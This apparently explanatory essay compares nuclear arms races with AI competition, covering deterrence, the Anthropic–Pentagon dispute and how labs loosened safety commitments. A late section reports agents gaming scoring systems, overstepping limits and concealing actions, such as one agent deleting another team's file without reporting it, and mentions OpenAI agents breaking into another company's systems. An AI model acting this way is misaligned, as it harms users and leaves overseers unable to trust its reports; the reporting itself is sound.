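The world had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950, about 20,000 in 1960 and more than 70,000 at the peak in 1986. The American stockpile peaked earlier, at about 31,000 in 1967, and had fallen to about 23,000 by 1986, while the Soviet stockpile grew from about 8,000 to about 40,000 over the same period. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary in the late 1970s, said of the Soviets, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Warhead counts exaggerate American restraint, since the United States was replacing many small weapons with more accurate missiles. Even so,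 it is hard to explain two decades of Soviet growth as a reaction to American numbers alone.

Arsenals shrank after 1986 as relations improved and the superpowers signed treaties. The world had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, as L'Orient Today reported in *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. That is 144 fewer than a year earlier, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) found that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, to 9,745. Of these, SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates that about 4,000 are deployed and 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert. China has been adding about 100 warheads a year, so the three-country version of Richardson's race may soon be the relevant one.

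### Two close calls

Large arsenals on high alert create the danger of a launch by mistake, which neither side wants. Governments have accepted more of this danger than they had to in order to be ready to fight quickly. Stafford and colleagues cite Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded and the commanders could not reach him. He knew that this increased the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command".

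During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo, although neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered or wanted it to. On October 27, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine, the B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear weapon. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow, the air inside was stifling, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun. By one officer's account, he ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, calmed him down. Other crew members remembered it differently, so it is uncertain how close he came to firing.

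On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not fully trust the system and doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Petrov could not have launched a counterattack himself, and his superiors might have waited for confirmation from radar, but they would have had only minutes to decide.

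### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson worried that arms races end in war, but he found only weak support for this in his historical work. He found that historians had mentioned an arms race in connection with 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. The political scientist Michael Wallace reported a much stronger link in 1979. In his data, 23 of the 28 serious disputes between major powers that followed an arms race led to war, compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes.

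Much of this gap arose because Wallace had split each world war into many separate wars, one for each pair of opposing countries, so two conflicts supplied most of his cases. Paul Diehl redid the count in 1983, combining those pairs and measuring military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars began without such a build-up.

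Even a solid correlation between arms races and war would not show that arms races cause war, because states that expect a war buy weapons. To deal with part of this problem, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl compared countries that were long-standing rivals with countries that were not. In 2011 they reported that arms races made war more likely only between rivals. This suggests that arms races make existing quarrels more dangerous, but a worsening quarrel could also produce both the arms race and the war. A cleaner test would need countries that armed for reasons unrelated to their rivals, and such cases are rare.

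Susan Sample, another political scientist, found that the link between arms races and war weakened after 1945. Nuclear weapons are one possible reason.

### The case for deterrence

Supporters of deterrence say the nuclear arms race prevented a worse disaster. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, because no conquest is worth the loss of their own cities. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war against each other, despite four decades of hostility and several crises. On this view, states did want the danger, because fear of destruction keeps the peace.

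The long peace may have causes other than nuclear weapons. John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers from fighting each other even without nuclear weapons. The peace could also be partly luck, because large wars were rare before 1945 too. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the lull in large wars would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out clearly from the earlier record. Nuclear weapons did not stop India and Pakistan from fighting a limited war in 1999, a year after both tested them.

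Deterrence could work most of the time and still cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose it prevents one war per century on the scale of the Second World War, which killed about 70 million people. That saves an average of 700,000 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, deterrence causes more deaths than it prevents, on average, once the yearly chance of such a war is above 0.035 percent. A single crisis since 1945 with a 3 percent chance of ending that way would raise the average above this level. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, though a war in 1962 would probably have killed fewer than 2 billion people because arsenals were smaller. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that decades without a nuclear war are not enough to establish that deterrence saves lives overall.

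### Weapons that states passed up

Rivalry does not always force states to build every weapon they can. Some states that could have built nuclear weapons have not, and the nuclear powers have abandoned some kinds of weapons. In the early 1960s the United States successfully tested engines for Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radiation along its path, but it canceled the project in 1964. Both the United States and the Soviet Union worked on weapons that would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but neither adopted them.

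These are fairly weak examples of restraint, because ballistic missiles and ordinary nuclear bombs did the same jobs better. Giving up a weapon that would have been useful is stronger evidence. Sweden had the reactors and the scientists for a bomb program in the 1950s, and its main worry was the Soviet Union, a nuclear power across the Baltic. It gave up the idea in the 1960s. The program would have taken money from its conventional forces, a Swedish bomb might have made the country a target, and many Swedes expected the United States to help if the Soviets attacked.

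Many other countries made similar choices. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Some of the others relied on American protection and some gave in to American pressure, so their restraint depended partly on a powerful ally, which the superpowers did not have. Restraint by one superpower also did not always lead the other to do the same. The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons program after the United States had given up its own.

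## How do commercial and state competition reinforce each other?

The false belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union lasted as long as it did partly because it suited Americans who wanted more missiles anyway. If false beliefs about rivals often suit domestic interests in this way, competition between firms and competition between states reinforce each other, and easing one would help ease the other. This could happen in four ways: firms can cite a foreign rival to resist regulation, governments can help or pressure firms to gain an advantage, investors can come to depend on the race continuing, and talk of a race can persuade rivals to join it.

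### Eisenhower's warning

On January 17, 1961, three days before he left office, President Eisenhower gave a television address warning against a "military-industrial complex", according to the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*. The United States had no permanent arms industry before the Second World War. By 1961, Eisenhower said, 3.5 million people worked in the defense establishment, and the country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in profit. He thought the country needed these forces, but he worried that people who depended on military spending would gain too much influence over policy. In the *Transcript of President Dwight D. Eisenhowers Farewell Address* (1961), he also warns of a "recurring temptation" to treat "some spectacular and costly action" as a miraculous solution.

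Eisenhower had recently fought such a battle over the B-70 bomber. He doubted that the country needed it once it had long-range missiles, and in late 1959 he cut the program back to a prototype. The Air Force and its allies in Congress fought for the plane, and Kennedy endorsed it in the 1960 campaign. As president, Kennedy came to agree with Eisenhower and canceled production in 1961. The bomber's supporters had kept the program going but could not get the plane into service.

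Eisenhower's own nuclear weapons policy had helped the military-industrial complex grow, according to the editor's introduction to his *Farewell Address* (1961) on the website Teaching American History. But the complex could not sustain its size without a rival state. As the Soviet threat faded, American military spending fell by about a third after inflation between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, although the arms industry had good reason to resist the cuts.

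The sums in AI are larger. Ferguson writes that capital markets may have to finance up to $9 trillion of spending over five years, an average of up to $1.8 trillion a year, which is nearly twice the American military budget. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, warns that the world economy is so exposed to the AI boom that a sharp change in sentiment would devastate markets. A government that wanted to slow AI down would therefore have to consider pensions and share prices as well as foreign rivals.

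The comparison with 1961 is imperfect because missile makers depended on governments that had enemies. AI companies also sell to hospitals, banks and law firms, so they would invest heavily in AI even if the world were peaceful. They need AI's growth to continue, and a foreign rival gives them a good argument for allowing it.

### Citing China, and helping the home team

Some of the industry's money goes to promoting that argument. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, raised more than $125 million in a year. Ferguson quotes its claim that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

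OpenAI has invoked the race with China in a dispute that had little to do with safety. In March 2025 it told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while copyright law restricted American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's stance on copyright as an example of companies using the race to oppose particular regulations. A year later, the White House said it thought training on copyrighted material was legal but left the question to the courts. OpenAI may not have changed anyone's mind, since the administration already favored the industry.

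US politicians from both parties argue that the country should beat China in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

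The argument had a more direct effect in May 2026, when it delayed and weakened an order on government review of advanced AI models. President Trump was about to sign a version that let developers voluntarily submit models for review before release. He postponed it at the last moment, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. Politico attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. On June 2 Trump signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

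In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) calls the China argument a "self-serving con" because its loudest advocates profit from faster development. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI rules. The advocates' financial interest doesn't settle whether the United States would lose something important by slowing down.

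Governments also help their companies directly. At the White House in January 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project by OpenAI and its partners. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes the project as justified by the need to stay competitive in the AI race. The money was private, but in 2026 the administration asked Congress to speed up permits for such projects. Chinese support is more direct. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) reports that China set up a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024, the third such round in a decade.

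### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also turn against a company that holds back. Until 2026 the AI company Anthropic was a favored military supplier. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and that the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic let military users analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could select and attack targets by itself.

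In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Claude as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

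Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, wanted a role in approving military operations and had become hostile in the press. He later said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude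 Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and says Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more broadly in the government's favor that a vendor the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its technology, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a software company to return a call.

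Hegseth had invoked two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom the law covers** | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
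| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and she thought several facts were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested every new version before using it. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Government agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos.

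The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Anthropic admitted that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those restrictions had already blocked some requests from government users. The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, each shaped by Anthropic's training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might prevent Claude from doing work the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The law in this case applied whether or not Anthropic's intentions were good.

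Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive sabotage and not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the decision could turn the law into a means of coercing suppliers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November.

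The appeals court ruled for the government, but its explanation is stronger evidence than Lin's that the government penalized restraint. The court said the government acted because Anthropic refused to drop its limits, while Lin thought the government was punishing criticism and might have quietly made a deal with Anthropic afterward. Refusing to buy from a company is an ordinary business decision, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic went much further. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

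But Anthropic's restraint concerned how the military used AI. The company had not proposed to slow its research, so the case does not show that the government would punish a company that did. Michael's reasons also did not depend on a race with China, since a government without rivals might want obedient suppliers too. Competition between companies mattered more directly. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he expected its competitors to accept his terms, and he would have been in a weaker position if they had all insisted on the same two limits. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

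### Is there a US–China race?

Many American executives and officials say their country is racing China to build superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this, concluding that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes a similar argument, and adds that many of the story's promoters benefit from it and that the real race is mostly between American companies.

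China's published plans partly support this view. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, and sets no target for building superintelligence. Hyams notes that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but that share is weak evidence of their ambitions, because American export controls have kept them from buying the best chips since 2022. Some Chinese companies do aim for human-level AI or beyond. In February 2025 Alibaba named AGI as its main goal and promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years.

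There is also plenty of evidence of rivalry between the American and Chinese governments. China responded to the American chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that China has told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. It also quotes an account of private conversations in which President Biden's senior officials judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead in AI.

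These findings are compatible. The two governments are competing hard over chips, industry and military power, but there is much less evidence that Beijing is directing a race to superintelligence, the claim Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects. The distinction matters because a race for one decisive prize gives both sides a reason to take risks now, while a contest over industry can continue for decades.

Talk of such a race could still help to start one. Werner calls the AI companies' warnings about China a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders believe that whoever comes second will be permanently subordinate, they have reason to catch up or to stop whoever is ahead. Amodei has also contributed to this talk, although he resisted the Pentagon. He proposed that democracies form an alliance to develop powerful AI before autocracies do. Current Affairs' *AI and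 Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that this proposal ignores the security dilemma.

It is hard to show that the industry's talk of a race has already intensified competition between states. China's metal restrictions and chip fund are easier to explain as responses to American export controls than to speeches by executives. Washington introduced its main controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the industry's later talk of a race cannot have caused them. The effect may be clearer now in diplomacy. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

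Thorbecke also thinks the fiercest pressure on American AI companies since ChatGPT's release has come from one another. If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing for the same customers and investors. Ferguson is therefore probably too optimistic in hoping that less rivalry between the superpowers would make the companies less cutthroat, though it would take away one of their best arguments against regulation.

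### When states restrain firms and trade restrains states

Some governments restrain their own companies even while competing abroad. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days before what would have been the largest such sale in history. Hyams also lists Chinese limits on AI, including rules on deepfakes and a court ruling that companies cannot replace workers with AI. The motives are partly political. In September 2026 the head of China's Ministry of State Security argued that AI threatened Communist Party rule and called for more control. A government that fears losing power at home has a reason to restrain AI companies whatever its rivals do.

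Companies can also have a stake in good relations between rival states. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, wants to sell them in China and has lobbied against controls that prevent it. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there with conditions, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. But a month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that China would win the AI race, partly because of American regulation. Nvidia was therefore using competition with China to argue for looser rules at home while also seeking permission to sell China better chips.

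Trade does not guarantee peace. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland has argued that the risk of war depends on whether states expect trade to continue. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, months after an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. By that reasoning, chip controls may slow China's AI development while giving China less to lose from a confrontation.

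## Have AI companies cut safety to keep up with rivals?

If Thorbecke is right that American AI companies feel the most pressure from one another, their safety decisions should reflect that pressure. Some companies have said that theirs do. But a company can have several reasons to shorten a test or drop a promise, and pressure from rivals may be the most comfortable one to give in public. For each change, it helps to ask what the company would have done without a rival close behind.

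### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if it confirms that another developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

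That last condition limits how far companies can cut protections. Suppose three companies score 9, 8 and 3 out of 10 for protection against some danger. If the first two followed OpenAI's rule, they could drop to just above 3 but no lower, because each has to stay above the company it is responding to. This would prevent a spiral in which every cut prompts a deeper one, but the least careful company would still determine how low the others could go.

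The rule also assumes that a second unsafe model adds little danger once the first is available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt this. A terrorist might not know about the first model, or might find two models more useful than one. The risk of losing control of AI probably adds up across models. If each unsafe model had an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of six would escape would be nearly 6 percent. OpenAI would also have to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, when companies have trouble assessing their own.

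OpenAI says it included the clause because its safeguards do less good if a rival has none. Williams and colleagues found that no company openly cites fear of a competitive disadvantage in its framework, though they suspect this fear plays a part.

So far the clause is only a permission, and in 2026 OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in at least one area. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger protections. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. That is a substantial overhead to accept while competing with rivals, but OpenAI accepted it only after its agents had broken into another AI company's systems.

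### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic dropped a more definite commitment on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original 2023 policy required it to pause development if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before adequate protections were ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do, as firms in a race to the bottom often do.

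Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the new policy. It said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had become hostile to regulation, and that some of the protections it would eventually need were more than any single company could provide. For example, according to a RAND report, it was "currently not possible" to meet the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments.

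Competition explains this change better than the technical problems do. A company without rivals would also have had trouble with its tests, but it could have responded to an unattainable security standard by waiting, as the old policy required. Waiting puts a company at a much greater disadvantage if someone else goes ahead. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement that Firstpost reproduces, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The explanation is convenient for Anthropic because it shifts responsibility to others, but it was also embarrassing for a company that had built its reputation on caution. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought Anthropic had broken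 its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

The 2026 policy replaced the promise with narrower ones that depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
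| One rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The first commitment fits the mathematical models in which a leader far enough ahead can take every precaution. The second matches how a player behaves in an assurance game. Anthropic promised to keep some protections whatever its rivals did, including those against helping novices make biological weapons. But it made no promise to delay in the last situation, where the pressure to race is strongest. It also warned that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

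### Less time for testing

In January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products and to speed up its reviews of possible harms. Google had been holding back similar technology until then, so the report is some of the clearest evidence that a rival's product changed a company's standards.

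OpenAI came under the same kind of pressure. According to the Washington Post, it squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to meet a launch date that fell the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check a new OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that these reports came out shortly before OpenAI published its clause about rivals.

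OpenAI explained that it had automated many of its tests. That could account for some of the difference, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation also does little to speed up experiments with people. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help with dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

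Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Frequent releases leave outside researchers less time to study each model before the next one comes out. But they don't necessarily mean that companies are less careful, because a small improvement on a well-tested model may need less testing than a big jump.

### How dangerous do experts think the race is?

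*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated each risk's severity from 1 to 5 and estimated its chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They did both twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

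Competitive dynamics shared the highest severity rating with two other risks:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

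With precautions, the estimated risk from competition falls by more than half, to well below the other three. The experts may think races are easier to control than dangerous technology. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

A catastrophe in this survey meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. Hurricane Katrina cost more than the financial threshold. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, so the 16.6 percent figure is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

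The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases, so experts were judging how much harm such a race would do, not whether competition makes companies careless. Only experts familiar with a risk rated its severity. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five picked most often.

### Competing to be safer

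Anthropic has long argued that competition can also make companies more careful. In what it calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a better safeguard and others follow because falling behind on safety would put them at a disadvantage. According to Williams and colleagues, a company with a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and talented staff, and may have more influence over future regulation. A good safety record also limits the damage to its reputation if something goes wrong.

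A company that neglects safety can lose staff to its rivals. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. The risk of such departures gives a company a reason to change only if it needs those people more than it needs to release products quickly.

Safety policies have spread widely. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies. Anthropic says that some competitors have built filters similar to its own against biological weapons, and that the principles behind the policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU.

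But companies may not have been copying Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had proposed such policies earlier in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, more than a dozen companies published theirs after signing the Seoul Commitments, which they made to governments at an international summit in 2024. Political pressure could therefore explain much of what looks like a race to the top. It could also explain much of a newer practice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, but by then OpenAI had faced months of criticism over its agents' behavior.

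Companies can also copy each other's loopholes. Williams and colleagues trace how the idea of judging risk against competitors spread. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in response to a rival, but only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. In October 2024 it broadened this to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind added similar language in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. By October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety policies referred to the idea, openly or by implication.

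The companies may have copied each other, or each could have noticed the same problem for itself. Google DeepMind also moved partly in the other direction. In September 2025 it removed a line that made its adoption of safety measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it kept other references to competitors.

Anthropic sees mixed results from the race to the top. It thinks its policy made it build better safeguards and encouraged others to adopt policies. It had also hoped that evidence of dangerous abilities would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but that largely did not happen.

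In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the company's decision to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic would answer that if careful developers dropped out, careless ones would lead. That answer works only if Anthropic does more to make its rivals careful than to pressure them by building powerful models itself. The spread of safety policies is some evidence that it makes rivals more careful, and the competitive pressure is hard to deny, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

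### Why do companies in the same market differ so much?

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often different companies' AI agents cheat (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test put each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. An agent cheated if it satisfied the scoring system without doing the job properly, or did the job by crossing a line it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

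OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that such cheating points to larger problems where more is at stake. InternetUA also cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

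Companies that compete for many of the same customers thus produced models that differ almost eightyfold in how often they cheat. Competition might raise or lower the rate for all of them, but pressure they share cannot explain the gap. Their positions in the race might explain it, because in some of the mathematical models, companies that are behind take more risks than those ahead, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders. But Google also has models near the front, and its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Such a wide gap within one company suggests that a model's design and training matter a great deal, whatever the pressure on its maker.

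An agent that deletes the wrong file also harms the business using it, so competition for customers should reduce cheating of this kind. The low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be partly a benefit of competition. Those rates are much weaker evidence about safeguards that mainly protect people who are not customers.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, gave Anthropic and OpenAI an overall C+ for safety, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies grades in the D range. None of the eight got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. Competitive pressure could explain these low grades if customers don't reward such plans. The grades could also be low because nobody yet knows how to control much more capable AI.

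### Haste has other causes

The effect of competition on AI safety is hard to isolate because there is no AI industry without it to use as a comparison. OpenAI took nine months to release its GPT-2 model in full in 2019, when it had fewer rivals, and tested GPT-4 for about six months before launching it in 2023. Its later tests were much shorter. Competition grew over those years, but OpenAI also gained hundreds of millions of users, took on large investments and automated much of its testing.

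Ambition can make a company hurry even without rivals. A founder who believes that AI will soon cure diseases may think that people will die with every month of delay. Leaders who doubt that AI is dangerous can also hurry, because they see long tests as a waste of time. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has dismissed warnings that AI threatens human survival, and a company whose leaders agree with him would have little reason to delay a release over that risk. Internal records could help distinguish these motives, but companies rarely make them public.

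## Would the danger remain without competition?

The Soviet Union had almost no private firms, yet its planners dried up most of the Aral Sea and its engineers designed the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. Critics of the competition argument cite such cases to show that ignorance, secrecy and bad organization can cause disasters by themselves. Others go further and argue that competition makes people safer, or that giving it up would let someone worse take control.

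### Disasters without private firms

The Soviet Union was itself competing with the United States in an arms race, which explains some of its disasters much better than others.

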